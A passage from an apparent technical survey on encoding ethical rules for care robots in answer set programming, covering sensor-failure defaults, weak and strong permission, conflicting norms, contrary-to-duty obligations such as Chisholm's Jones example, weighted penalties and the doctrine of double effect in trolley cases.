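| no | no | leave them closed and say why |
| no | yes | open the curtains |

These verdicts match the English rule, but the table omits two unexpected results. The published program has a variable where this one has `curtains`, so it covers anything the user asks the robot to open, and the robot would refuse to open the wardrobe for an undressed user. Both versions check whether the person asking is dressed, so if a dressed visitor makes the request while Ada is undressed, the first clause makes opening the curtains obligatory. The English rule assumes a single user, so writing it didn't require a decision about whose privacy to protect.

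Step 1 also involves a choice about how to group the exceptions. The paper mentions in a footnote that the last exception could instead apply whether or not the earlier ones do. The two groupings can give different results when a later condition is true and an earlier one is false. In the curtain rule, this happens only if the user is dressed and distressed, and both groupings then open the curtains, so testing a translator on this rule alone would not show which grouping it implements.

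A rule from De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, does show the difference. Their robot coaches patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. When a patient stops exercising, it waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

- If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages the patient.
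- If it has already done that, it asks on its screen what the patient would like.
- If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The two groupings give different results for a patient who has done every repetition and is in pain. The first exception doesn't apply, so under the nested grouping the robot never checks the others, and it shows the next exercise. Under the other grouping it calls the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the nested order so that the robot would try encouragement before interrupting a session, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. That division may be reasonable, but a carer who reads the English sentence would probably expect the robot to call the nurse whenever the patient is in pain.

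### How hard the reasoning is

A robot with many such rules has to find out which obligations they imply. In classical logic, a set of rules implies an obligation if the obligation holds in every situation that satisfies all the rules, where a situation makes each elementary statement either true or false. The curtain paper proves that this question is coNP-complete, even if every condition and every obligation is a single statement or its negation. A single counterexample, which is quick to check, shows that an obligation doesn't follow, but showing that it does follow means ruling out every possible counterexample. Thirty statements allow about a billion situations, and no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

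The proof shows that SLEEC rules can express 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a list of conditions of the form "p or q or r" can all be true together. Each condition becomes a rule, "if not p then r, unless q", which requires nothing when q is true. The rule and the condition both fail exactly when p, q and r are all false. A fast method for SLEEC rules would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, and no fast method for 3SAT is known.

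If every condition is a negated statement and every obligation is an unnegated one, the question can be answered in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the rules. Each translated rule, rewritten as a list of alternatives joined by "or", then contains at most one negated statement. Swapping true and false throughout gives lists with at most one unnegated statement, which a computer can settle without guessing by working forward from established facts.

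Renaming conditions makes this restriction milder, although the paper calls restrictions of this sort drastic. If "silent" means that the user hasn't asked, and "calm" means that the user isn't highly distressed, then the conditions of the curtain rule become "not silent", "not dressed" and "not calm", which are all negated. Renaming stops working when one rule depends on the user being dressed and another on the user being undressed, which is likely in a robot that helps people to dress.

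The curtain program takes less computation because it examines only one situation, in which any statement without support is false, rather than every situation that fits the facts. It has no cycle through `not`, so it runs in linear time once names have replaced the variables. That replacement can be slow, because the number of copies of a clause can grow exponentially with the number of variables in it, as Eiter and colleagues show. A clause with five variables and ten possible names for each has 100,000 copies. The curtain clauses have one variable each, so a household of three needs only three copies of each.

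Classical reasoning about the curtain rule would be just as easy if the robot always had a reading for every condition. The two methods differ when a reading is missing. Suppose that Ada asks, and the robot knows that she is calm but not whether she is dressed. The program still gives a definite verdict, whereas classical logic implies neither that the robot should open the curtains nor that it should leave them closed, because Ada could be dressed or undressed.

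### When a sensor reports nothing

The curtains stay closed if `not dressed(ada)` is true, which it is when Ada is undressed but also when someone has hung a towel over the camera. In the second case, Ada may be fully dressed, but the robot will refuse her request to open them and tell her that she has no clothes on. The published test case doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because it represents an undressed user by omitting the fact that the user is dressed.

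The published programs also contain a dummy fact, that "someone else" is dressed, because every term in a body has to appear in some head. The dummy fact suppresses a useful error. Without it, Prolog would normally stop if the clothing detector had never reported anything about anyone.

The English rule has the word "undressed" in it, and a programmer could quite naturally use that as the basic term:

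```
obligatory(open(curtains)) :- asks(U, open(curtains)), not undressed(U).
obligatory(open(curtains)) :- asks(U, open(curtains)),
    undressed(U), highly_distressed(U).
forbidden(open(curtains)) :- asks(U, open(curtains)),
    undressed(U), not highly_distressed(U).
```

When the sensors work, this program opens and closes the curtains in the same cases as the first one. When the clothing detector reports nothing, `not undressed(ada)` is true and the robot opens the curtains, even though Ada may be undressed. So what the robot does when the camera fails depends on whether the programmer uses a word or its opposite, and the programmer can't tell from the English rule which to choose.

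In both programs, if the distress detector fails, `not highly_distressed(ada)` is true and the robot takes Ada to be calm. It would then leave an undressed user in a panic behind closed curtains. In a bedroom, wrongly keeping the curtains closed is probably the better mistake, because the user can ask again but can't undo being seen. Designers should still choose the default deliberately for each sensor.

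Strong negation allows the program to notice that it doesn't know. Gupta and colleagues list the conditions that a programmer can build from the two kinds of negation:

| Condition | p is known to be true | p is known to be false | p is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| `p` | holds | fails | fails |
| `-p` | fails | holds | fails |
| `not p` | fails | holds | holds |
| `not -p` | holds | fails | holds |
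| `not p, not -p` | fails | fails | holds |

The last row makes it possible to write a clause especially for a missing reading. Here is the curtain rule with three possible states of clothing (the clause for explaining the refusal changes in the same way as the third one):

```
obligatory(open(curtains)) :- asks(U, open(curtains)), dressed(U).
obligatory(open(curtains)) :- asks(U, open(curtains)), highly_distressed(U).
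forbidden(open(curtains)) :- asks(U, open(curtains)),
    -dressed(U), not highly_distressed(U).
obligatory(ask_if_dressed(U)) :- asks(U, open(curtains)),
    not dressed(U), not -dressed(U), not highly_distressed(U).
```

If Ada is calm, the three programs compare as follows:

| Report about Ada's clothes | With `not dressed` | With `not undressed` | With `-dressed` |
|---|---|---|---|
| dressed | open | open | open |
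| undressed | leave closed | leave closed | leave closed |
| nothing | leave closed | open | ask Ada |

Besides the change of symbol, the second clause needed its condition that the user is undressed removed. A direct translation would have kept it as `-dressed(U)`. Then, if Ada were distressed and the camera were covered, the robot couldn't tell whether she was dressed, so neither of the first two clauses would apply and it would have no duty to open the curtains. But the rule requires it to open them for a distressed user whether or not she is dressed. In classical logic, the duty follows from considering both cases, but a logic program doesn't reason by cases in this way. The programmer therefore has to notice that clothing makes no difference and delete the condition.

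Strong negation also allows facts to contradict each other. If one camera reports `dressed(ada)` and another reports `-dressed(ada)`, the program has no answer set, so the robot gets no verdict about the curtains or anything else. The software that combines the sensor readings has to resolve such contradictions before it passes facts to the program.

Strong negation doesn't help either if that software reports a negative fact without evidence. Assadi and Inverardi propose to decide whether somebody is dressed by adding up scores for garments and comparing the total with a threshold that the user sets, 0.8 in their example. A top (0.4) with trousers or a skirt (0.5) is enough, as is a dress alone (1), but one sock and a hat (0.23 together) are not. This is a sensible way to handle a word whose meaning varies from person to person, but their procedure starts from zero and returns "undressed"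 if it runs out of garments before it reaches the threshold. If the camera is covered, it detects no garments, and the program receives `-dressed(ada)` even though the camera never saw Ada. The detector needs a third output for when it can't see the person.

Replacing every `not` with strong negation would be a mistake. The robot would then need proof that Ada hasn't asked for anything, and since nobody sends it such reports, it would wait forever. A workable rule of thumb is that no report of an event, such as a request, usually means that it didn't happen. A measure such as clothing always has a true value, so no report means that the robot failed to get it. The rule has exceptions. A fall is an event, but if the fall detector is switched off, the lack of a report is no evidence that nobody has fallen.

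A badly placed default can also make a program conclude that someone has done their duty when it has no evidence that they did. Gupta and colleagues consider a man named Jones who ought to go and help his neighbours. Someone might write this as `go :- not -go.`, which means that Jones went unless there is evidence that he didn't. If the program has no information about what Jones did, it concludes that he went. A care robot with a similar clause for "the nurse gives the evening medicine" could record a dose that nobody gave.

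### Permitted unless forbidden, or forbidden unless permitted

The curtain rule begins with a request. Suppose that nobody has asked for anything, Ada is undressed, and the robot has a routine of opening the curtains at eight o'clock. None of the clauses applies, so the program derives neither an obligation nor a prohibition. Whether the robot may open the curtains now depends on a default that the rule doesn't contain:

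```
permitted(A) :- action(A), not forbidden(A).
forbidden(A) :- action(A), not permitted(A).
```

The first clause gives weak permission, so the robot may open the curtains on Ada. Under the second clause, the robot needs strong permission and has none, so it leaves them closed. A program should not contain both clauses for the same action, because together they form a cycle through `not`. Each action that no other rule mentions then doubles the number of answer sets, so ten such actions give 1,024.

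Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, explain why a system of rules needs both kinds of permission. An action is weakly permitted if no rule prohibits it. A strong permission is stated expressly and can override a prohibition, as when a sign bars everyone from a building site except authorised staff. They add that an express permission can be useful even before there is a prohibition to override, because it can stop later prohibitions from taking effect.

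Their examples also show two ways to get permission wrong. In the first, one rule keeps vehicles out of a park and another requires emergency vehicles to go in. Neither rule is marked as stronger, so in their logic the two block each other. An ambulance then has no proven duty either to enter or to stay out, and both courses are weakly permitted. Nothing forbids them only because the rules are deadlocked, which is a poor reason for a robot to act. In the second example, a driver may not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign allows it. A programmer with no way to express permission might write the exception as a duty. If that rule prevails, every driver who reaches the sign has to turn round. Governatori and colleagues avoid this with a kind of rule that can block a prohibition without creating a duty, and they show that reasoning in the logic still takes only linear time.

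In ASP, the most developed treatment uses a policy language that Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed in 2008, called the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language. It has separate statements for "permitted" and "not permitted", and each can be strict or can begin with "normally", which allows exceptions. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) still uses the same forms. *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (2023) gives the translation of the two "normally" statements, shown here with `condition` for whatever the policy requires:

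```
permitted(E) :- condition, not ab(d), not -permitted(E).
-permitted(E) :- condition, not ab(d), not permitted(E).
```

The term `ab(d)` means that the rule labelled `d` meets an exception. Because permission has a strong negation here, an action can fall into a third category, in which no rule permits or forbids it. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, call such an action underspecified. The older term, "weakly compliant", is confusing because it has been used in two ways. In *APIA* (2021), it describes an action whose status the policy leaves unclear. Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, apply it to every action that the policy doesn't forbid, including those it expressly permits.

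Tummala and Inclezan work with a small set of traffic rules in which a car may normally cross a junction on green and must not cross on red. If the light has failed and shows nothing, crossing is underspecified. A car that defaults to "permitted unless forbidden" drives through, while one that defaults to "forbidden unless permitted" waits until somebody repairs the light. A good driver would do neither, and the remedy is to add a rule for broken lights. The third category, underspecified, is useful because it shows the designers that this rule is missing.

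A middle course is to let the robot take underspecified actions but prefer those with express permission. Glaze and Inclezan adopt three modes of this kind from earlier work. In Safe mode, an agent never does anything forbidden and gives priority to the plan with the highest percentage of expressly permitted actions. In Normal mode, it also avoids forbidden actions but gives priority to a short plan. In Risky mode, it ignores the policy. They tested the modes on a simulated mining robot that had to collect gold, silver and iron in that order from a grid of nine locations. The plans took 14 steps in Safe mode, 12 in Normal and 7 in Risky.

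Those figures don't show how much a preference for express permission lengthens plans. The example policy contains only prohibitions, and the Safe plan is longer because an extra rule keeps the robot out of medium-risk locations. The preference is also flawed because it depends on the percentage of actions that are expressly permitted. An agent that needs one underspecified action can improve its score by adding permitted actions that serve no purpose. Minimizing the number of underspecified actions instead would remove that incentive.

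None of these papers tests which default suits which action, but the consequences of forgetting a rule are a fair guide. A forgotten prohibition under "permitted unless forbidden" lets the robot do something wrong, while a forgotten permission under "forbidden unless permitted" makes it useless in some situation, and usually somebody notices and complains. The first default therefore suits actions that are mostly harmless, easy to reverse and permitted on too many occasions to list, such as turning its head, crossing a room or switching on a lamp. The second suits the few actions that can injure someone, expose them or commit them to something, such as giving medicine, starting a video call or unlocking the front door. Governatori and colleagues cite a legal example of the second default, the Australian credit law, which bans lending business in general and then permits it to people with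 a licence.

A program can use both defaults if it marks the actions that need express permission:

```
forbidden(A) :- guarded(A), not licensed(A).
licensed(A) :- obligatory(A).
permitted(A) :- action(A), not forbidden(A).
guarded(open(curtains)).
```

The second clause is easy to forget. Without it, the robot could have a duty to open the curtains but no permission to do so, because whoever wrote the duty took the permission for granted. The policy language of Gelfond and Lobo has no built-in rule that a duty implies permission, and Tummala and Inclezan note that a policy can oblige an agent to do something that it also forbids. The second clause prevents the clashes that the default would create. The next section covers clashes between two rules that somebody wrote on purpose.

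With these four clauses, the eight o'clock routine leaves the curtains closed unless somebody adds a permission, such as one that lets the robot open them in the morning if Ada is known to be dressed. The clauses also settle a case that strong negation had left open. When Ada asks the robot to open the curtains and the camera is covered, the three-state program has the robot ask her whether she is dressed, but derives no verdict on opening them. Under "permitted unless forbidden", the robot could ask her and open them before she answered. Because opening the curtains is on the guarded list, the robot has to wait for her answer.

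## Handling exceptions, conflicts and broken rules

The clauses of the curtain rule can't clash, because their conditions exclude one another. Rules written by different people usually have no such protection. Suppose that a hospital wants its robot to bring water to any patient who asks, while the surgical ward forbids giving water to patients who are fasting before an operation:

```
obligatory(give(water, P)) :- asks(P, water).
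forbidden(give(water, P)) :- fasting(P).
asks(omar, water).
fasting(omar).
```

The program has one answer set, in which giving Omar water is both obligatory and forbidden. The solver accepts this because `obligatory` and `forbidden` are just two different words to it. Only a statement and its strong negation clash automatically. To make these two clash, the programmer has to add a constraint:

```
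:- obligatory(A), forbidden(A).
```

Now the program has no answer set. That exposes the conflict, but it also leaves the robot without a verdict about any other patient. The check is more useful before the robot goes to work, when the designer can let the solver vary the facts. In place of the constraint and the two facts about Omar, the designer writes:

```
conflict(A) :- obligatory(A), forbidden(A).
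{ asks(omar, water) }.
{ fasting(omar) }.
:- not conflict(give(water, omar)).
```

The braces let the solver include a statement or leave it out. In the only answer set, Omar asks for water while fasting, so the designer learns that the rules conflict only in that case.

Two duties can also conflict when nothing is forbidden, as when the robot must simultaneously fetch water and help somebody who has fallen. To detect this, the program needs to know which actions are incompatible. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) points out that incompatibility depends on context. For example, most people can watch a film while browsing the internet, but perhaps not on an old smartphone.

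### Exceptions, priorities and weights

The simplest remedy is an exception, written with negation as failure:

```
obligatory(give(water, P)) :- asks(P, water), not exempt(P).
exempt(P) :- fasting(P).
```

Because `exempt` is a separate term, adding an exception, such as one for patients who can't swallow safely, takes one new clause and no change to the original rule. The method goes wrong when two rules are exceptions to each other, because they then form a cycle through `not` and the program has a separate answer set for each verdict.

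Explicit priorities keep the ranking apart from the rules. Each rule gets a name, and a fact states which one is stronger:

```
fires(request, P) :- asks(P, water).
fires(fast, P) :- fasting(P).
stronger(fast, request).
beaten(R, P) :- fires(R, P), fires(S, P), stronger(S, R).
obligatory(give(water, P)) :- fires(request, P), not beaten(request, P).
forbidden(give(water, P)) :- fires(fast, P), not beaten(fast, P).
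```

Both rules apply to Omar, but the fasting rule overrides the request, so only the prohibition remains. Without the third clause, the program would return both verdicts. In a more cautious version, a rule loses to every conflicting rule it doesn't outrank, so two conflicting rules with no ranking between them cancel out. Defeasible deontic logic works like this, as in the previous section's ambulance example. A deadlock about Omar's water then doesn't affect the verdicts about other patients. The six clauses above are a very small meta-program, meaning a program that reasons about other rules. Governatori (2024), in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, implements the full logic as an ASP meta-program and measures its performance on a set of benchmarks.

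The third remedy is a weak constraint, written `:~`, which puts a price on an answer set instead of excluding it. In the brackets, the weight comes before the `@` sign and the level after it:

```
{ do(give(water, omar)) }.
:~ asks(omar, water), not do(give(water, omar)). [1@1]
:~ fasting(omar), do(give(water, omar)). [1@2]
```

Giving the water incurs a penalty of 1 at level 2, and withholding it incurs a penalty of 1 at level 1. The solver minimizes the penalty at the highest level first, so the robot withholds the water. It would do so even if withholding the water violated a thousand level 1 constraints, so two norms should have different levels only if one breach of the more important norm is worse than any number of breaches of the other.

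Hatschka and colleagues assign levels by drawing an arrow from each obligation to every less important one. Obligations with no outgoing arrows get the lowest level. They then remove these, give the next level to the obligations that now have no outgoing arrows, and repeat. The procedure fails if the arrows form a circle. Lesser duties that should add up go on the same level, so that three duties of weight 1 together equal one duty of weight 3. Hatschka and colleagues used the solver DLV, and this method needs a change to work in clingo, which counts identical brackets only once. Breaking three duties marked `[1@1]` therefore adds a penalty of only 1 in clingo. Adding a different name to each bracket, as in `[1@1, door]`, restores the full penalty.

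### Standard deontic logic and the case of Jones

The constraint against being both obligatory and forbidden corresponds to the first of three principles that standard deontic logic adds to ordinary propositional logic (O p again means "it is obligatory that p"):

- **D:** If O p, then not O(not p).
- **K:** If O(p implies q), then O p implies O q.
- **NEC:** If p is a theorem, then O p is a theorem.

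Together, K and NEC make every logical consequence of an obligation obligatory too. For example, "the letter is mailed" implies "the letter is mailed or burned", so a person with a duty to mail a letter also has a duty to mail it or burn it, and could fulfill that second duty by burning it.

Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply because someone has broken another obligation, cause more serious trouble. The previous section's Jones, who ought to go and help his neighbours, comes from an example that Roderick Chisholm introduced in 1963:

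1. Jones ought to go: O go.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(go implies tell).
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: not go implies O(not tell).
4. He doesn't go: not go.

The four sentences contradict each other, although they seem consistent. Applying K to the first two yields O tell, the last two yield O(not tell), and D rules out having both. Since a contradiction implies everything in classical logic, it follows that Jones has a duty to do everything.

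Rewriting either conditional creates a different problem, because the new sentence follows from another one and no longer gives Jones a separate instruction. If the second sentence becomes "go implies O tell", it follows from the fact that Jones doesn't go, because a classical "if" with a false condition is true. If the third becomes "O(not go implies not tell)", it follows from "O go". Kowalski and Satoh (2018), in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, make the general point that different representations lead to different problems.

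Timing can resolve some cases. We can treat the duty to go as lasting only until Jones fails to go, when a duty to keep quiet replaces it. Gupta and colleagues cite a variant from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot that has no such moment. There ought to be no dog, but there is one. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, and if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign.

Robots often need rules for what to do after they break another rule. For example, a robot must not give water to a fasting patient, but if it does, it must tell the nurse.

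### Obligations as constraints

Gupta and colleagues, as the first section described, write the obligation that p as `:- not p.` and the prohibition of p as `:- not -p.` A plain constraint can't cope with Jones, because `:- not go.` and the fact `-go.` together leave no answer set. They therefore turn the constraint into a clause that undermines itself, and let the breach disarm it:

```
-go :- not go, not -go.
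:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

The first clause excludes any candidate in which nothing else supports `go` or `-go`, but it no longer applies once another clause supplies `-go`. The program also needs `go`, `-go`, `tell` and `-tell` as abducibles, so that there are candidates to check. These are the candidates in which Jones settles both questions:

| Candidate | First three clauses only | With the fact `-go` |
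|---|---|---|
| {go, tell} | survives | excluded |
| {go, -tell} | excluded | excluded |
| {-go, tell} | excluded | excluded |
| {-go, -tell} | survives | survives |

Candidates that leave either question open also fail. The full program has a single answer set, in which Jones stays at home and keeps quiet, and there is no contradiction.

In the middle column, where Jones has not yet decided, going and staying both survive and neither ranks higher, because the first clause excludes only candidates that leave the question open. This is a weakness, since a robot that chooses its own actions could escape a duty to go by deciding not to go. The encoding of the gentle murder puzzle, in which killing is forbidden but anyone who kills must do it gently, has the same problem. Not killing and killing gently both survive, and nothing in the program ranks not killing higher.

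A longer example from Gupta and colleagues, about a borrowed car, avoids this by giving the constraint its own name, `fail_to_return_car`, and letting only an excuse disable it. The borrower has to return an intact car, but the duty lapses if the car is wrecked. If the borrower keeps the car without an excuse, the program has no answer set. It therefore gives no guidance after an inexcusable breach, which is where contrary-to-duty rules matter most.

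### A permission that turns into a duty

The clause for permission has a different fault. Gupta and colleagues translate "p is permitted" as `:- -p.`, which excludes every answer set containing `-p`. This makes sense if `-p` means that p is impermissible, but in the Chisholm program `-go` means that Jones does not go. Permission to go would therefore exclude every answer set in which he is known to stay at home.

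Suppose that a robot may vacuum the hall but need not. With `:- -vacuum.` and `vacuum` as an abducible, there are two answer sets, {vacuum} and the empty one, which Gupta and colleagues regard as the right result for something that is possible. But the empty answer set doesn't describe a robot that leaves the hall alone. It leaves open whether the robot vacuums. A planning program usually has to settle such questions, with a clause like this:

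```
-vacuum :- not vacuum.
```

Now {vacuum} is the only answer set, so vacuuming is required rather than merely permitted. Adding the permission not to vacuum, written as `:- vacuum.`, leaves the program with no answer set.

This happens because standard deontic logic counts p as permitted if p is true in at least one acceptable world. A constraint applies to each answer set separately, so it can't require that at least one of them contain p. The remedy is to write constraints only for the duties and prohibitions, then use brave reasoning to check whether any surviving answer set contains `vacuum`. If the hall is normally off limits, a `licensed` condition like the one in the previous section can lift the ban without obliging the robot to vacuum.

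### Keeping the record of a broken rule

In the answer set {-go, -tell}, nothing indicates that Jones ought to have gone. Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre (2023), in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, discuss this as the drowning problem: once a program withdraws a broken prohibition, it can no longer derive the fine for breaking it. Gupta and colleagues have a second version of the Chisholm program in which the duty to go has a separate name:

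```
ignore_obligation :- not go, not ignore_obligation.
ignore_obligation :- -go.
```

The answer set becomes {-go, -tell, ignore_obligation}, and a fine could depend on the new term. This is a partial solution, because the term means only that Jones did not go. If the duty applied only when the neighbours needed help, the second clause would still derive ignore_obligation when they needed none.

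The fuller version of the car program has this defect. A borrower without money counts as failing to return the car with a properly charged battery, even when the battery needs replacing and the duty to keep it charged doesn't apply. Gupta and colleagues remark that the exception isn't necessary in that case. The verdict is still correct, but someone reading the log after an incident would see what looks like a breach that never took place.

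A reliable record requires the duty to stay in the answer set after somebody breaks it. Cabalar and colleagues therefore treat "p", "p is obligatory" and "p is forbidden" as three independent statements. Their pattern for conditional duties, applied to Jones, gives:

```
obligatory(go).
obligatory(tell) :- holds(go).
obligatory(tell) :- obligatory(go), not -holds(go).
forbidden(tell) :- -holds(go).
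violated(go) :- obligatory(go), -holds(go).
```

Here `holds(go)` means that Jones actually goes. He must tell the neighbours if he goes, or if he has a duty to go that he hasn't yet broken. With no facts about what he does, he ought to go and ought to tell them. Adding `-holds(go)` replaces the duty to tell with a prohibition on telling, while `obligatory(go)` remains alongside `violated(go)`. Standard deontic logic reached a contradiction because it derived both a duty to tell and a duty not to tell, which the condition `not -holds(go)` prevents.

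Some broken rules do make the same thing both obligatory and forbidden. In another standard example, a cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A white fence is a fence, so whoever has built one is under a duty to have a fence and a prohibition against it. Cabalar and colleagues accept this combination and weaken the constraint that corresponds to axiom D:

```
:- obligatory(A), forbidden(A), not holds(A), not -holds(A).
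```

The clash between the two norms is tolerable once the facts settle whether A holds, because one of the norms is then already broken. If nothing settles it, the clash is a genuine dilemma and the constraint excludes the answer set. But if a robot's program decides for every action whether the robot performs it, whether A holds is settled in every candidate answer set. The weakened constraint then never applies, and Omar's conflict would go unnoticed. Designers should therefore run the check on the rules and observed facts alone, before adding the choice of actions.

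Manteiga Moar (2024), in *Deolingo*, built a tool for this logic on top of clingo. Cabalar and Moar, in *deolingo*, describe its `--weak` option, which turns the weakened constraint into a weak constraint in the solver's sense. With this option, the tool names the action that is both obligatory and forbidden, instead of reporting only that the program has no answer set. The tool also has separate terms for obligations that are violated, fulfilled or undetermined. If a nurse must give a medicine and there is no report of whether it was given, the tool treats the obligation as undetermined rather than violated.

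*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) handles the same cases differently, by requiring each derived obligation to be consistent with the known facts. The duty not to kill follows when no facts are assumed, and the duty to kill gently follows once a killing is a fact. To establish the breach, a reviewer would have to compare the two derivations, whereas the explicit style keeps both duties in one answer set.

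Deadlines affect when a duty counts as broken. A robot that has until noon to deliver a medicine hasn't broken its duty if the medicine is still undelivered at eleven. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, distinguish duties to act at once, duties to keep something up until a deadline, and duties to achieve something at least once before it. In general, deciding whether a set of their formulas can be satisfied is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially. They also identify a fragment that needs only polynomial memory and can still express ordinary planning problems with duties.

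### Ranking the ways of falling short

Recording breaches doesn't by itself make a program avoid them. Kowalski and Satoh address this by reading "you ought to do p" as the goal "p or s", where s is a less desirable outcome, and preferring models in which p is true. For example, the goal might be that motorcyclists wear a helmet or risk something worse than the discomfort of wearing one. Breaking the rule doesn't make the goal impossible, because s also satisfies it. An obligation follows from the goals if it is fulfilled in all the best models.

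This approach deals sensibly with a conflict between equally strong obligations. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man in occupied France ought to join the Resistance and ought to stay with his mother. If neither choice is better, there are two best models, one in which he joins and one in which he stays. An action is obligatory only if it is true in every best model, so neither joining nor staying is obligatory by itself, but doing one or the other is.

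*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* replaces the preference with numbers. In this 2026 paper, each norm has a weight, and the cost of a decision is the total weight of the norms it violates. If Jones's duty to go has weight 2 and the other two norms have weight 1, the costs are:

| What Jones does | What he violates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| goes and tells them | nothing | 0 |
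| goes without telling them | the duty to tell | 1 |
| stays at home and says nothing | the duty to go | 2 |
| stays at home but says he is coming | the duty to go and the ban on telling | 3 |

Jones should go and tell them, and if he doesn't go, he should keep quiet. The constraint encoding gave only the second half of that advice. The last row has a higher total penalty than the third for any positive weights, because it adds a second violation. The order of the middle rows depends on the weights. If the duty to tell had weight 2 and the duty to go had weight 1, Jones should stay at home when his phone is dead. Chisholm's sentences don't determine whether he should, so the person who chooses the weights has to decide.

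The same paper handles ignorance by judging each action by its worst case among the situations the agent considers possible. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether Omar is fasting, and the fasting rule has weight 3 and the request rule weight 1. Withholding the water breaks a rule of weight 1 in either case, while giving it could break a rule of weight 3, so the robot withholds it. This caution comes from a stated judgement about which mistake is worse, not from a programmer's choice between a word and its opposite.

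Weak constraints can implement such rankings, but the encoding affects whether the answer set records an overridden duty. In the method of Hatschka and colleagues, the solver chooses a candidate list of obligatory actions, a hard constraint makes the agent perform all of them, and weak constraints penalize each norm that the list omits. In one example, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner when the child needs to go to hospital. The duty to the child has the higher priority level, so the best answer set contains that duty alone. No answer set may contain an obligation that the agent doesn't carry out, so the promise to the friend is left out, and a robot with this program would have no basis for apologizing to the friend.

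Exceptions also take more care. If a cottage by the sea may have a fence, that fence needn't be white. Hatschka and colleagues have to add the seaside exception to both the ban on fences and the rule that a fence must be white, because their colour rule applies to any fence, forbidden or not. In the version by Cabalar and colleagues, the colour rule applies only to a forbidden fence, so one permission makes the exception to both rules.

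In 2023, Hatschka and colleagues tested their method on the video game Pac-Man, using a program that vetoed forbidden moves by a trained player. In 1,000 games with a ban on eating ghosts, the player ate an average of 0.031 ghosts per game, compared with 0.043 under an earlier supervisor that used defeasible deontic logic. The average running time was 6.7 seconds, compared with 10.1 for the earlier supervisor. These times reflect differences in software as well as in how the norms were written, since the earlier supervisor relied on a separate theorem prover and the test didn't include the ASP implementation that Governatori published a year later.

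In another variant, the ban on eating orange ghosts lapsed for the rest of the game once the player had eaten any ghost. Under this rule, the player ate an average of 0.043 orange ghosts per game, up from 0.018 under the full ban. The rule was deliberate, but a robot's designer could accidentally write the same rule by treating a breach as an exception.

For a robot, it seems best to record every breach explicitly and then attach the cost to the record. Here is the water example in that form, with `water` short for giving Omar water:

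```
fires(request) :- asks(omar, water).
fires(fast) :- fasting(omar).
do(water) :- not -do(water).
-do(water) :- not do(water).
broken(request) :- fires(request), -do(water).
broken(fast) :- fires(fast), do(water).
level(request, 1).
level(fast, 2).
:~ broken(R), level(R, L). [1@L, R]
obligatory(explain(omar)) :- broken(request).
obligatory(tell(nurse)) :- broken(fast).
```

When Omar asks for water while fasting, the robot withholds it in the best answer set, which also records a breach of the request rule and a duty to explain. If the robot has already given him the water, the fact `do(water)` removes the choice, and the answer set records a breach of the fasting rule and a duty to tell the nurse. The only cycle through `not` represents the robot's options, and a conflict between these rules can no longer leave the program without an answer set.

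Under this arrangement, the robot will break any rule if the alternative carries a higher penalty. A hard constraint is still appropriate for the few actions that the robot should never take, whatever the penalty for the alternatives. The designer then has to make sure that the hard constraints always allow some fallback, such as stopping and calling a person, or the robot can again end up with no permissible option and no verdict.

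## Telling intended harm from side effects

Killing one person to save others is an obvious candidate for a hard constraint, but banning every action that causes a death would go too far because sometimes people die whatever the agent does. Under the doctrine of double effect, an agent may cause harm as a foreseen side effect of achieving a greater good, but may not intend harm as the means to it.

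The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes Thomas Aquinas on self-defence. Aquinas held that a person who kills an attacker while intending only to save their own life does nothing unlawful, unless they use more force than they need. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, break the modern doctrine into four conditions on an action with a good and a bad effect:

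1. The action in itself is good or neutral.
2. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
3. The agent intends only the good effect.
4. The good effect is at least as great as the bad one.

### Six trolley cases

*Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2009) uses logic programs to apply the doctrine to six versions of the trolley problem. In each, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who can't get off the track, and someone can save them by an action that kills one man. The last column gives the majority judgment that the legal scholar John Mikhail reported in 2007.

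| Case | The action | What saves the five | Most people's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | turn the trolley onto a side track where a man is standing | the trolley leaves their track | permissible |
| Footbridge | shove a heavy man off a bridge onto the track | his body stops the trolley | impermissible |
| Loop Track | turn the trolley onto a side track that leads back to the five, with a heavy man on it | his body slows the trolley | impermissible |
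| Man-in-front | turn the trolley onto a side track with a heavy object on it and a man in front of the object | the object slows the trolley | permissible |
| Drop Man | throw a switch that drops a heavy man from a bridge | his body stops the trolley | impermissible |
| Collapse Bridge | throw a switch that brings down a bridge with a man on it | the bridge stops the trolley | permissible |

In all three impermissible cases, a man's body stops or slows the trolley. Physical contact doesn't explain why these cases are impermissible, because in Drop Man the agent only throws a switch, as in Bystander.

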